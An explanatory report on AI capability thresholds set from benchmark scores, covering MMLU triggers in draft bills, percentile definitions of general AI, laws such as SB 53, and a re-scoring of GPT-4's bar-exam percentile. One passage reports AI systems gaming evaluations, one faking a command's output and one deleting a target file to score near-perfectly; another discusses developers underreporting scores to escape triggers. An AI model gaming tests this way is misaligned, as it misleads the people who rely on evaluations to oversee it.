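# Setting AI capability thresholds from test scores, and whether benchmarks predict real-world autonomy

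## What a capability threshold is and what a test score can say

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers a duty when a system reaches it. The duty might be to add safeguards before release, to seek a permit or, in the strictest proposals, to stop development. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written such thresholds into their safety frameworks, and legislators have drafted others.

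Evaluators usually determine whether an AI system has reached a capability threshold by using a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets them compare systems. The measurable condition that counts as reaching the threshold is called the trigger. It might be a score of 80 percent on a benchmark, or a result better than that of nine in ten human test-takers. Such a trigger is convenient, but it rests on two assumptions: that the test measures the ability it is meant to measure, and that the score predicts what the system can do outside the test without human help or correction.

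### Risk, capability and compute

Regulators ultimately want to limit harm, and a capability threshold is only one way to do that. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds and compute thresholds. A risk threshold states how likely and how severe a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable. Older industries use these routinely. For example, the US aviation regulator's limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI equivalent might cap the increase in the chance that criminals will use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage. A compute threshold concerns only the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models as posing systemic risk when their training took more than 10^25 floating-point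 operations (single arithmetic steps).

Developers can easily measure compute and forecast it before training begins, but it is a very rough guide to danger. Risk estimates address harm directly, but Koessler and colleagues consider them too unreliable to settle a decision, and a company that wants to release a product has a reason to estimate low. Capability is easier to test than risk and more closely tied to harm than compute is. It is still a proxy, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a system, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend compute as a first filter and capability thresholds as the main trigger for safety measures, with risk thresholds helping to decide where to set the capability thresholds. A company that skips the risk estimate can easily tolerate far more danger from one capability than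 from another without noticing.

Any capability threshold is partly arbitrary. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, compare it to setting a speed limit at 65 miles per hour rather than 66, and they do not consider this a reason to have no threshold. They ask that the chosen measure track the risk, resist evasion, be clear to the companies it binds and allow for revision, since they expect every fixed number to go out of date. Test scores are probably weakest at resisting evasion. They can be gamed, meaning that a score rises without any gain in the underlying ability because the developer has trained for the test or the system has found a shortcut.

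### From a feared harm to a trigger

Getting from the harm that worries a regulator to the number that triggers a duty takes several steps, and each can fail separately. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through a cybersecurity example in which an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The official fears that software developers at power plants and similar sites, who have no security training, will use the system to attack their employer. These developers can already program and they know the site, but they lack the skill of moving from one machine to another inside a protected network, so that becomes the capability to test. The threshold is a system that can write code that spreads through the network and does damage 10 percent of the time.

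The step from harm to capability fails when the analyst picks an ability whose absence was not preventing the harm, or overlooks a route to the harm. Mapping every such route is close to impossible for a general-purpose technology, and Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a few key scenarios. Later steps do not correct an error made here, so evaluators may measure the wrong ability very precisely.

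How well a test score reflects a capability depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Evaluators have used problems from a well-known student hacking competition to gauge how dangerous a model is in cybersecurity, but Gekker and colleagues point out that some of those problems are general computer-science puzzles, such as finding a path through a maze. The test setting can also be unrealistic, because evaluators often cut off internet access for safety, while real attackers have it.

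*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks, while 38.2 percent drew on human examinations and other existing material. Only 53.4 percent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. The review covered conference papers up to 2024, so it is weaker evidence about the private tests developers run on their own systems.

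A related property, predictive validity, is the degree to which a score predicts a later outcome outside the test. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand. A model's score on those problems is a poor guide to how it will do with large numbers.

A test score can be too high because of contamination, which means that the system's training data included test items or their answers. Gekker and colleagues describe a model that, in a hacking exercise, wrote out a command and its correct output without running the command. It then submitted the right answer, presumably from memory. In another case, the task was to produce output identical to the contents of a certain file. The system deleted the file, output nothing, and received a nearly perfect score.

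A test score can also understate what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes government testing bodies from the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU and elsewhere, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that a model may have abilities it does not display under default settings. Scores depend heavily on the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A model may fail a task when it can only type a reply, but complete it when a scaffold lets it run code and read the error messages. A score therefore describes a model and scaffold together, on a particular budget. It also carries sampling error, which most benchmark papers leave out. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

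The last step in turning a test score into a trigger is deciding how high a score is too high. According to Gekker and colleagues, whether a system that succeeds at 5 percent of a set of attacks is dangerous depends on the threat. That success rate is enough for an attacker who can keep trying freely, but of little use to one who gets a single attempt. They want experts to agree on the threshold while designing the test, because a dispute over what counts as crossing it is much more damaging once the results are in.

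A trigger also stops working when its test reaches saturation, meaning that the best systems score so near the ceiling that the test no longer separates them. Saturation especially affects rule-out tests, which are easy enough that evaluators take failure to show that a dangerous capability is absent. For example, a system that cannot find a planted flaw in a short program is unlikely to find an unknown one in an operating system. Once a system passes, evaluators lose this reassurance, but they still don't know whether it has the dangerous capability. Even a failure is reassuring only if the evaluators drew out the system's best effort and the test covered a wide enough range of tasks. Gekker and colleagues ask how many similar tasks a system must fail before anyone can conclude that it would fail the rest, but they leave the question open.

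### Raw scores, percentiles and cut scores

A raw score, usually the number of correct answers, is one of several ways to report the same performance. A score of 70 out of 100 means little unless the reader knows how hard the questions were.

A percentile is the percentage of people in a reference group who score below a given result, so it depends on which group the evaluator picks. Suppose 70 correct answers beat 90 of 100 people who have failed the examination before, but only 50 of 100 people who are taking it for the first time. The same score is then at the 90th percentile of the first group and the 50th percentile of the second. The choice of group matters a great deal for the percentile that OpenAI reported for its model GPT-4 on the bar examination. A high percentile also does not establish competence, because if hardly anyone in the group can do the task, the person at the 90th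 percentile may be unable to do it either.

A cut score is a point on a test's scale at or above which scores are "reported, interpreted, or acted upon differently" from scores below it, according to Ohio University's *Assessment Glossary*, which reproduces definitions from the US National Council on Measurement in Education. A capability threshold triggered by a benchmark score is a cut score, and professional licensing bodies have long experience of setting them.

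### How licensing examinations set the line

Exam designers start work well before anyone discusses a pass mark. Paul Sackett, a psychologist who helped to evaluate the New York bar examination in the early 1990s, described the steps to Marshall (2025) in *How To Diagnose What Ails the New York Law Exam?*. The designers first determine the content domain, which is the knowledge and skill that a minimally competent practitioner needs. They then write a plan that samples from each part of the domain, and panels of experts rate how each question relates to the domain and how much it matters in practice. On Sackett's account, a test is valid to the extent that evidence supports the inference that a person who scores above the pass mark can practise safely.

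Experts use their judgment to set the line. Schwartz (2025), who directs psychometrics at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, describes how 84 panellists (judges, practising lawyers, law teachers and admissions officials) did this in May 2025 for a new American bar examination. They first agreed on a description of the "minimally qualified candidate", a new lawyer who only just deserves a licence. For each multiple-choice question, every panellist then estimated what percentage of such candidates would answer correctly, discussed the estimates with the others and made a second estimate. This is a version of the Angoff method, which averages the estimates to get the pass mark. If the panel's estimates for three questions are 60, 80 and 70 percent, the pass mark for those three is 70 percent.

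For written answers, the panellists read real scripts without seeing the grades and chose two they judged just good enough to pass. If graders had given those scripts a 3 and a 4, the pass line went between 3 and 4. On the final day, the panel stated which pass marks and failure rates it would consider reasonable, as a check on its other judgments. NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) gives the resulting recommendation, a range of 610 to 620 on a scale from 500 to 750. Each jurisdiction still sets its own pass mark.

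Albanese (2017) surveys the established methods and explains that they all depend on judgment of this kind. He cites a recommendation of 15 to 20 experts for a high-stakes examination. He also describes an alternative nicknamed BOGSAT, for "bunch of guys sitting at a table", in which people pick a number without systematically examining the questions or anyone's answers. He thinks this is probably the most common approach, and considers it tolerable for a course grade but indefensible for a licence. Readers can fairly ask which of the two procedures a given AI threshold resembles.

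Even a carefully set line would not transfer automatically to an AI system, because the panel was judging people. Sackett's team sorted the multiple-choice questions in the 1992 New York examination into those that relied more on memory and those that relied more on reasoning, and found that the two sets ranked candidates almost identically. He attributes this to capable students knowing what the examination will cover and preparing for all of it. He adds that if the examiners dropped a component, the skills it tested would probably fade. A pass is therefore informative partly because candidates who have some of the relevant abilities tend to have the others. An AI system acquires its abilities differently, so evaluators have to find out whether they go together in the same way.

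### Answering and acting

Autonomy is completing a goal over many steps in a real setting without human help or correction. Knowing contract law, for example, is different from running a contract case for six months. An exam question gives the facts and signals that they contain a legal problem. A lawyer running a case has to find out what happened from a client who leaves things out, decide which documents to demand, keep track of deadlines, notice in the fourth month that an assumption from the first was wrong, and repair the damage.

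Bar examiners do not claim that their test covers all this. According to Schwartz, the minimally qualified candidate may still need guidance in complex analysis and professional judgment. Sackett told Marshall that the 1992 New York examination left out factual investigation and case planning.

A system can score high on separate questions and still fail a long task, because each step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a task has 200 steps, each of which must go right, and errors are independent and never repaired. A system that gets 99 percent of steps right finishes the task with probability 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, the probability is about 82 percent. On a hundred-question exam, these two systems would usually score within a point or two of each other. The figures are only an illustration, because real systems catch some of their own mistakes and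 real mistakes can make later steps harder.

Testing whole tasks is the obvious remedy, and Sackett favors work samples when there is time for them. But work samples generally need far more testing time than multiple-choice questions to yield as much information, and judging them consistently takes trained graders. AI evaluators face the same pressure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that automating grading can push evaluators towards abilities a machine can easily score, at the expense of the ability they set out to measure.

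## Thresholds written as scores and percentiles in bills, treaty proposals and definitions

Several groups that want governments to restrain AI development have put a test score into a draft law or treaty proposal. Two chose MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. The researchers who built the test estimated that specialists answering questions in their own fields would score about 90 percent. Each question stands alone and has a known answer, so an MMLU score is at best indirect evidence about autonomy.

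### The Center for AI Policy's 70 and 80 percent

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, launched in 2023 with a plan for a federal authority that would monitor AI hardware and license the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. A model would count as frontier AI if it met any one of several criteria, which included a score of 70 percent on MMLU and thresholds for the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the amount of text in its training data.

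AI systems had already crossed this trigger before the Center for AI Policy proposed it. Critics quickly replied that 70 percent was about the level of GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first ChatGPT, which they thought was very far from posing a catastrophic risk. OpenAI had reported a score of 70.0 percent for that model in March 2023. One commenter on the group's launch post added that dozens of modified versions of Llama 2, which Meta lets anyone download, already scored above 70.

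The group answered that it had deliberately set the line well before catastrophe. The government would have the power to refuse any model that met the definition, but would not have to refuse them all. Nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so a definition wide enough to include every dangerous model will also include harmless ones, which a fast-track exemption would let through.

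With this answer, the group no longer has to show that a system scoring 70 percent is dangerous, only that one scoring below 70 percent is safe. That makes MMLU a rule-out test, which needs its own evidence. A model trained narrowly for hacking could do badly on questions about law and geography and still be dangerous, although the group's other criteria might catch it. By late 2023 the 70 percent threshold also ruled out none of the leading systems, so it could not help an official decide which of them deserved attention.

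Critics also worried about the agency's workload. One searched for "Llama-2" on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and got 3,276 results. Another argued that an agency with thousands of harmless models to approve would either become a nuisance to everyone or pass them all without scrutiny. In response, the group dropped the criterion about training data, softened its claim about how few developers the plan would affect, and said it intended to move to tiers, with reporting duties for weaker systems and licences only for stronger ones.

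The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced a complete draft statute containing the tiers, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The blogger Zvi went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*. A system whose final training run used fewer than 10^24 operations was "low-concern" and carried no apparent duties. Above that line it was "medium-concern", and its developer had to register a training plan, including the finished system's expected scores on benchmarks that the new agency chose, and then test the system every month. If the system reached 80 percent on any benchmark listed in the bill's definitions, the developer had to report this and stop training. The system was then "high-concern", and the developer needed separate permits to use the hardware, train the system, possess the finished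 model and deploy it.

The 80 percent trigger, like the 70 percent one, led to closer examination, but crossing it was much more expensive because it halted a training run that might have cost many millions of dollars. A year before the bill appeared, GPT-4 had already passed 80 percent on MMLU, the test the group had used in 2023. The bill dealt with this by exempting existing systems, and it offered a short form for specialised tools such as weather forecasting and fraud detection. Jules Robins, whose comments on the bill Zvi reproduces, thought the short form could miss a developer who trains a powerful model for a narrow purpose, such as predicting supply and demand, and ends up with one that has broad abilities.

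The drafters expected their thresholds to become outdated, so the bill required the head of the agency to review those for high-concern systems every year and correct any that were inadequate. Zvi objected that this works in only one direction, because the official must ask whether a threshold is adequate but not whether it is still necessary. The bill did not define the top tier, "extremely high-concern" systems, and gave the agency twelve months to do so. The group's next draft, in the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), bases permits on independent private audits.

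Gladstone AI, a company that wrote an action plan on advanced AI for the US State Department, was more cautious about numbers. In a reply to the commentary *On the Gladstone Report*, it explained that every numerical threshold in its plan was an example, meant to show how a regulator could calculate a consistent set. It had avoided recommending any, it said, because the field was changing so quickly. This avoids the risk of recommending the wrong number, but leaves legislators without a specific threshold to vote on.

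### PauseAI and the GPT-4 line

PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an international treaty that would allow powerful general AI systems to be trained only if their safety can be guaranteed. The October 2024 version of its proposal (PauseAI, 2024) applied this rule to systems "more powerful than GPT-4", defined as models with more than 10^12 parameters, more than 10^25 training operations, or capabilities that developers expect to exceed GPT-4's. The February 2025 version (PauseAI, 2025) kept the first two criteria but replaced the third with capabilities "expected to exceed a score of 86% on the MMLU benchmark".

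PauseAI's page gives no reason for choosing 86 percent, but the figure probably comes from the 86.4 percent that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in March 2023. PauseAI seems to have replaced a comparison with GPT-4 with a number that anyone could check. The two are not quite equivalent, because GPT-4 itself scores above 86 percent. Its margin is so small that the method of testing matters. Sampling error on 14,000 questions is only about 0.3 of a percentage point, but researchers who refined the prompts and corrected for mistakes in the test got GPT-4 to about 89 percent, according to a comment on the Center for AI Policy's launch post. A trigger at 86 percent therefore also needs a rule about prompts.

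GPT-4 had passed this threshold almost two years before PauseAI proposed it. That is less of a fault for PauseAI than it would be for a licensing agency, because PauseAI wants development to stop now and so aims to set the threshold at or below the current frontier. The word "expected" is a harder problem. The treaty has to stop a training run before it happens, so someone must forecast the score of a model that does not exist yet. The number of operations in a planned run is much easier to forecast, which may be why PauseAI kept the two other criteria. PauseAI also warns in both versions that model evaluations alone are not enough.

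Neither group explained how it chose its exact number. The Center for AI Policy explained why it wanted an early threshold, but gave no procedure for choosing 70 percent over 65 or 75. Neither group described anything like the expert panels that set pass marks for the bar examination. Nobody seems to have asked which MMLU questions a barely dangerous AI system would get right, and it is hard to see how anyone could answer that.

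### Percentiles in definitions of general AI

Definitions of general AI often compare systems with people. *Levels of AGI*, by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), ranks systems by performance. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. "Skilled" adults are those with the relevant ability, so a system's English writing is compared with that of people who can write English. A general system must meet the standard on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper rated the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging", the level below Competent, at which a system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.

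*Levels of AGI* rates autonomy separately from performance, on a scale from tool to independent agent. Higher performance makes more autonomy possible, but people choose how much to grant. A system at the 90th percentile of skilled adults might work only as an adviser, so the percentile alone does not determine how it will act without supervision.

The forecasting website Metaculus uses both raw scores and percentiles in its long-running question about when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. A single system must pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to distinguish it from a person by conversation. It must also score at least 90 percent on a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test, and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from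 the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. To exclude memorised answers, the SAT criterion allows fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data. A developer that trains on a large part of the internet can hardly certify that it has met this limit. OpenAI reported an SAT mathematics score for GPT-4 well above the 75th percentile, but that result alone doesn't show that GPT-4 met the training-data condition or passed the other three tests.

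The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, uses a stricter definition that requires a system to do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

How a definition combines results often matters more than the percentile it sets. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill classed a system as "high-concern" if it reached the threshold on any one listed benchmark, whereas the Metaculus and Forecasting Research Institute definitions require success on every criterion. A system with uneven abilities could therefore be "high-concern" under the bill for years before it met either definition. The choice of rule should depend on the purpose. Requiring only one success suits a regulator who fears a particular ability, while requiring all of them suits a forecaster who asks when machines can replace people in general.

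A percentile also requires a comparison group. Universities and licensing bodies collect scores from thousands of candidates, but hardly anyone has comparable data on how well "skilled adults" manage a project or run a laboratory. If an evaluator recruits 50 professionals, only five will be above the 90th percentile, and the standard error near that point is about four percentile points, so a system that appears to be at the 90th percentile could easily be at the 84th or the 96th. Recruiting professionals who represent "skilled adults" is even harder than recruiting enough of them.

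### Noise at the line

Even with a good benchmark and a well-chosen threshold, chance can determine whether a system near the threshold crosses it. Suppose a test has 50 items and a trigger at 80 percent, or 40 correct answers, and a system would get 75 percent right on an unlimited supply of similar items. On 50 items it will average 37.5 correct answers, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.75 × 0.25), or about 3.1. Forty is less than one standard deviation above that average, and by the binomial formula the system has a 26 percent chance of reaching it and setting off the trigger, even though its true rate is below 80 percent.

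A system with a true rate of 85 percent should set off the trigger, but 12 percent of the time it will fail to do so because it gets 39 or fewer items right. The table shows how changes to the rule affect both this error and the opposite one, assuming that every test uses fresh items and that success on each item is independent of the others.

| Rule | False alarm (true rate 75%) | Miss (true rate 85%) |
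|---|---|---|
| 50 items, trigger at 80% | 26% | 12% |
| 200 items, trigger at 80% | 6% | 2% |
| 50 items, must reach 80% on two tests in a row | 7% | 23% |
| 50 items, trigger lowered to 70% | 84% | 0.2% |
| 50 items, twelve monthly tests, any crossing counts | 97% | almost 0 |

Only the longer test reduces both errors. Averaging four 50-item tests has the same effect, provided that the items are new each time. Repeating the same 50 items removes the randomness in a system's answers but not the luck in which items the evaluators chose. Requiring a system to cross the line twice protects the developer, while lowering the trigger protects the public. The Center for AI Policy's early line was a safety margin of this second kind. Such a margin makes sense when crossing the line leads only to more tests or a short form, but it is much harder to justify when crossing the line stops a training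 run.

Monthly testing under the 2024 bill, perhaps unintentionally, makes it more likely that a system will cross the threshold by chance. A system whose true score stays at 75 percent all year will almost certainly score above 80 percent at least once. With 200 items, the probability over twelve months is still about one in two. A bill that requires repeated tests could avoid this by averaging recent results or requiring a second test to confirm a crossing.

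The uncertainty is usually larger than these figures. Benchmark items often come in related groups, and a system that fails one item tends to fail the rest of its group, so 50 items may provide only as much information as 20 or 30 independent ones. The choice of prompt and scaffold can also shift the true rate by several points.

A developer can also exploit noise in test scores. If a system with a true rate of 85 percent takes ten separate 50-item tests, the chance that at least one result falls below the threshold is about 72 percent. A developer who can choose which result to report can therefore usually find a passing one, so the rule has to specify in advance which test counts.

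### For and against a fixed number

A fixed score is hard to dispute. A company whose model gets 84 percent cannot argue that it is below 80, whatever it thinks of the risk, and outsiders with access to the model can repeat the test. A fixed score also leaves officials little room to favour one company over another. For the bill's permits, officials would weigh factors including an applicant's reputation and its record at forecasting capabilities. Zvi worries that such discretion lets a government shut out newcomers or anyone who has annoyed it.

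Zvi is unpersuaded by purely technical rules, because a determined company could game almost any set of them. If officials may not ask whether a developer is acting in bad faith, the rules have to be much stricter to give the same protection. A sharp cutoff makes the problem worse, since a model that scores 79 percent escapes every duty that one scoring 80 percent must meet. The bill tried to deter cheating by making it a misdemeanour to sabotage a benchmark score intentionally to avoid scrutiny, and Zvi thought it should be a felony. But a developer can honestly report 79 percent without sabotaging anything, by testing with a plain scaffold and a small budget and postponing improvements until after the test. Proving intent would then be difficult, so a score trigger needs rules about how hard the tester must try to get the model's best score.

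The more obvious weakness is that fixed scores go out of date. When they were published, the 70 percent and 86 percent thresholds already failed to distinguish future systems from existing ones, and leading models have since scored above 90 percent on MMLU. A harder benchmark would postpone the problem, but legislators would still have to choose a number before knowing how quickly systems will improve, and that number can remain in law through several generations of models.

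### Measuring from the frontier, or measuring inputs

A trigger can move automatically if it is set relative to the current frontier. One commenter on the Center for AI Policy's launch post suggested setting it as a percentage of the best existing system's performance, with an agency choosing the tests and percentages once a year and in emergencies. If the best model scores 60 percent on a hard benchmark and the trigger is 90 percent of that, any model scoring 54 percent or more is covered. The 2024 bill used a relative threshold without a number. Its high-concern tier included systems with capabilities "at or very near the frontier of AI development".

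This design focuses on the few most advanced developers and does not go out of date as a fixed score does. However, it measures a system's rank, which is a poor guide to its danger. A model that could help build a weapon this year could still do so in two years, when better models have pushed it out of scope. If progress stalled at a harmless level, the leading models would still be covered. The calculation also works poorly near a test's maximum score. When the best model scores 98 percent, a threshold of 90 percent of that score is about 88, and many much weaker models may qualify. Developers would also need to know their rivals' unpublished scores to predict whether a new model would be covered.

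Compute and revenue thresholds don't rely on tests, so they aren't affected by prompts, leaked questions or the tester's effort. Both are rough guides to danger, and compute thresholds also become outdated. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) points out that developers have trained sophisticated models with less compute than earlier ones needed, and expects the trend to continue. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, after ten years a run of 10^24 operations would produce a model that had originally taken about 10^27. A fixed compute threshold would then miss models it once would have caught. It can also cover too many ordinary developers as falling hardware costs let more of them exceed it.

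The JOLT Digest article stresses that a regulation needs clear criteria if it is to apply only to certain models. This helps explain why legislators have preferred an imperfect count of computing operations to a more meaningful judgment of a model's ability.

### What the laws use

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a capability trigger. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as the best models improve. As *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* explains, regulators can establish high impact by benchmarks or by an official decision, and the law presumes it once training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A provider above the compute line may argue that its model is an exception. Annex XIII lists criteria for the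 European Commission to consider when it designates a model, including the model's benchmark results, level of autonomy, the tools it can use, its size and its number of users. The Act sets no threshold score on any benchmark, so in practice the compute figure is the only part of the definition that a developer can apply on its own.

California and New York set their thresholds in compute and money. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Legislators then replaced it with the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which repeals the earlier article. The law firm Davis Polk describes the final version as closer to California's law, with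 an identical compute threshold.

In both states the count includes later training and fine-tuning, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work into stages. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), both laws identify large developers by annual revenue of more than $500 million, so a small company that trains an extremely capable model could face lighter duties than a large one with a weaker model. New York also requires some connection with the state and exempts accredited colleges engaged in academic research.

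SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, but it lets them choose those thresholds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus around this approach, with bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts that also centre on developers' published safety frameworks.

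The laws differ in who can change a threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold and add benchmarks without new legislation. California's Department of Technology reviews the state's definitions and recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the review must consider whether a definition allows early and simple determinations that people outside the company can verify. Compute can be determined early and simply, but outsiders can usually only estimate it. A benchmark score is easier for outsiders to verify, but only once the model exists. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises California's arrangement as too hard to update, and notes the bill's own acknowledgement that it may go out of date.

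A 2025 federal bill would have been similarly rigid. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that the bill set a threshold of 10^26 operations and let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on July 23, 2026, would set national rules for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk. Its oversight requirements vary with the size of the developer, according to The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws the bill would override.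 If Congress passed the bill in that form, the federal government would decide who is covered, instead of the states.

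## Examination percentiles re-scored: the case of the bar examination

The best-documented test of a percentile claim concerns GPT-4's performance on the American bar examination. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and has since replaced it several times. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) listed a score of 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Examination, which OpenAI put at about the 90th percentile. GPT-3.5 had scored 213, which OpenAI put at about the 10th. The legal press repeated the claim, for instance in ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*.

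### Where the score and the percentile came from

The Uniform Bar Examination lasts 12 hours over two days. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two longer tasks, in which candidates draft a legal document from a supplied file of facts and legal sources. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 scored 297 points on the full examination: 157 for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the longer tasks. Most states that use the examination set the pass mark between 260 and 270. GPT-4 answered 75.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against a human average of 68 percent, but did worse than the average student in constitutional law and torts.

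Katz and his co-authors conducted the simulated bar examination that OpenAI reported, so their study does not independently confirm OpenAI's figure.

The percentile has a much weaker source than the score. OpenAI explained how it calculated percentiles for most of the other examinations in its report, but not for this one, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the examination, does not publish any. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) suggests that the figure may have come from an online percentile chart mentioned in a footnote to an early draft of the Katz paper. Illinois published the best-known charts of this kind, for its own similar examination, until 2019. Its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

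### One score, four percentiles

Illinois holds its bar examination in February and July, and February is a poor choice for comparison because most of the people who take it then have already failed in July. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. In February 2023, 35 percent of repeaters passed, compared with 62 percent of first-time candidates. A score of 280 is therefore at the 73rd percentile on the February chart but only the 48th on the July one. Using the July chart lowers GPT-4's percentile from about the 90th to the 68th.

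The July group also includes repeaters, who make up about 23 percent of candidates nationally. Nobody publishes the full distribution of first-timers' scores, so Martínez estimated it by assuming a normal curve. First-timers average 143.8 out of 200 on multiple choice, and examiners scale the written half to match, which gives a mean total of 287.6. He then calculated the standard deviation, σ, from New York's pass rate as σ = (x − μ)/z, where x is the pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the number of standard deviations from the mean that corresponds to the share of candidates who failed.

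Martínez's published percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points above the mean, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations, which puts it at the 62nd percentile of first-time test-takers.

To compare GPT-4 with people who had qualified as lawyers, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. On his curve, that removed 31 of every 100 first-time takers. GPT-4 had outscored 62 of the 100, including all 31 who failed, so it had outscored 31 of the 69 who passed, or 45 percent. He repeated the calculation for each half of the examination.

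| Reference group | Whole examination | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-timers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's abstract puts the whole-examination score in the last row at the 48th percentile, but his results put it at the 45th, and later work such as *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) uses the lower figure. The estimates for the last two groups depend on assumptions, such as that anyone who scored below 135 on one half failed, even though a strong multiple-choice score can offset weak essays. He concedes that this is unrealistic but expects the errors to cancel out on average. The order of the rows is more certain than the exact numbers, because removing weak candidates from a group can only lower the percentile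 of a given score.

Suppose a law imposed a duty on any system that reached the 50th percentile on the bar examination. With the same answers, GPT-4 would have reached that percentile when compared with three of these groups but not with the fourth. The percentile definitions of general AI that refer to "skilled adults" also leave the choice of comparison group open.

The right comparison group depends on the purpose. The pass mark alone is enough to determine whether GPT-4 could have met the examination requirement for a licence. For a comparison with lawyers, the best of the four groups is the people who passed, though they are beginners. But as Martínez points out, candidates have little professional reason to score far above the pass mark, so a very high percentile means less than it does on a law school entrance test, where every extra point can help.

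### What held up in the score

Martínez also checked the score. He ran the multiple-choice questions 50 times and got an average of 75.6 percent, almost exactly the original result. Changing the setting that controls how random the model's answers are made no significant difference, but changing the prompt did. GPT-4 got 70.9 percent right with a bare instruction to answer the question, and 79.5 percent with a tailored prompt that included worked examples. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. Candidates' scores are bunched near the middle of the scale, so a gain of less than nine points in accuracy moves the model past about a third of the people who passed.

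The grading of the written half is less reliable. A law professor and a practising attorney, who both co-wrote the Katz paper, agreed on grades by comparing GPT-4's answers with "representative good" answers from real candidates. Official graders receive special training and detailed guidance for each question, and they first mark 30 practice essays blind until their scores are consistent. The paper's two graders reported no such guidance or training, and they knew they were marking GPT-4's work. Maryland, which supplied the good answers, does not disclose their scores. The researchers also gave GPT-4 the parts of each written question one at a time, an advantage that candidates do not get.

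Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not reproduce the official grading process. They sent sample answers to other lawyers, who gave scores at least as high, and they published all the answers so that readers could judge them. Still, small grading errors can change the percentile substantially. Martínez calculates that if the true written score were nine points lower, GPT-4's percentile on the written half would fall from the 42nd to the 24th among first-timers, and below the 5th among those who passed.

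The finding that GPT-4 passed still holds. Its score was 28 points above the usual pass mark, and the graders would have had to make very large errors for its true score to fall below that mark.

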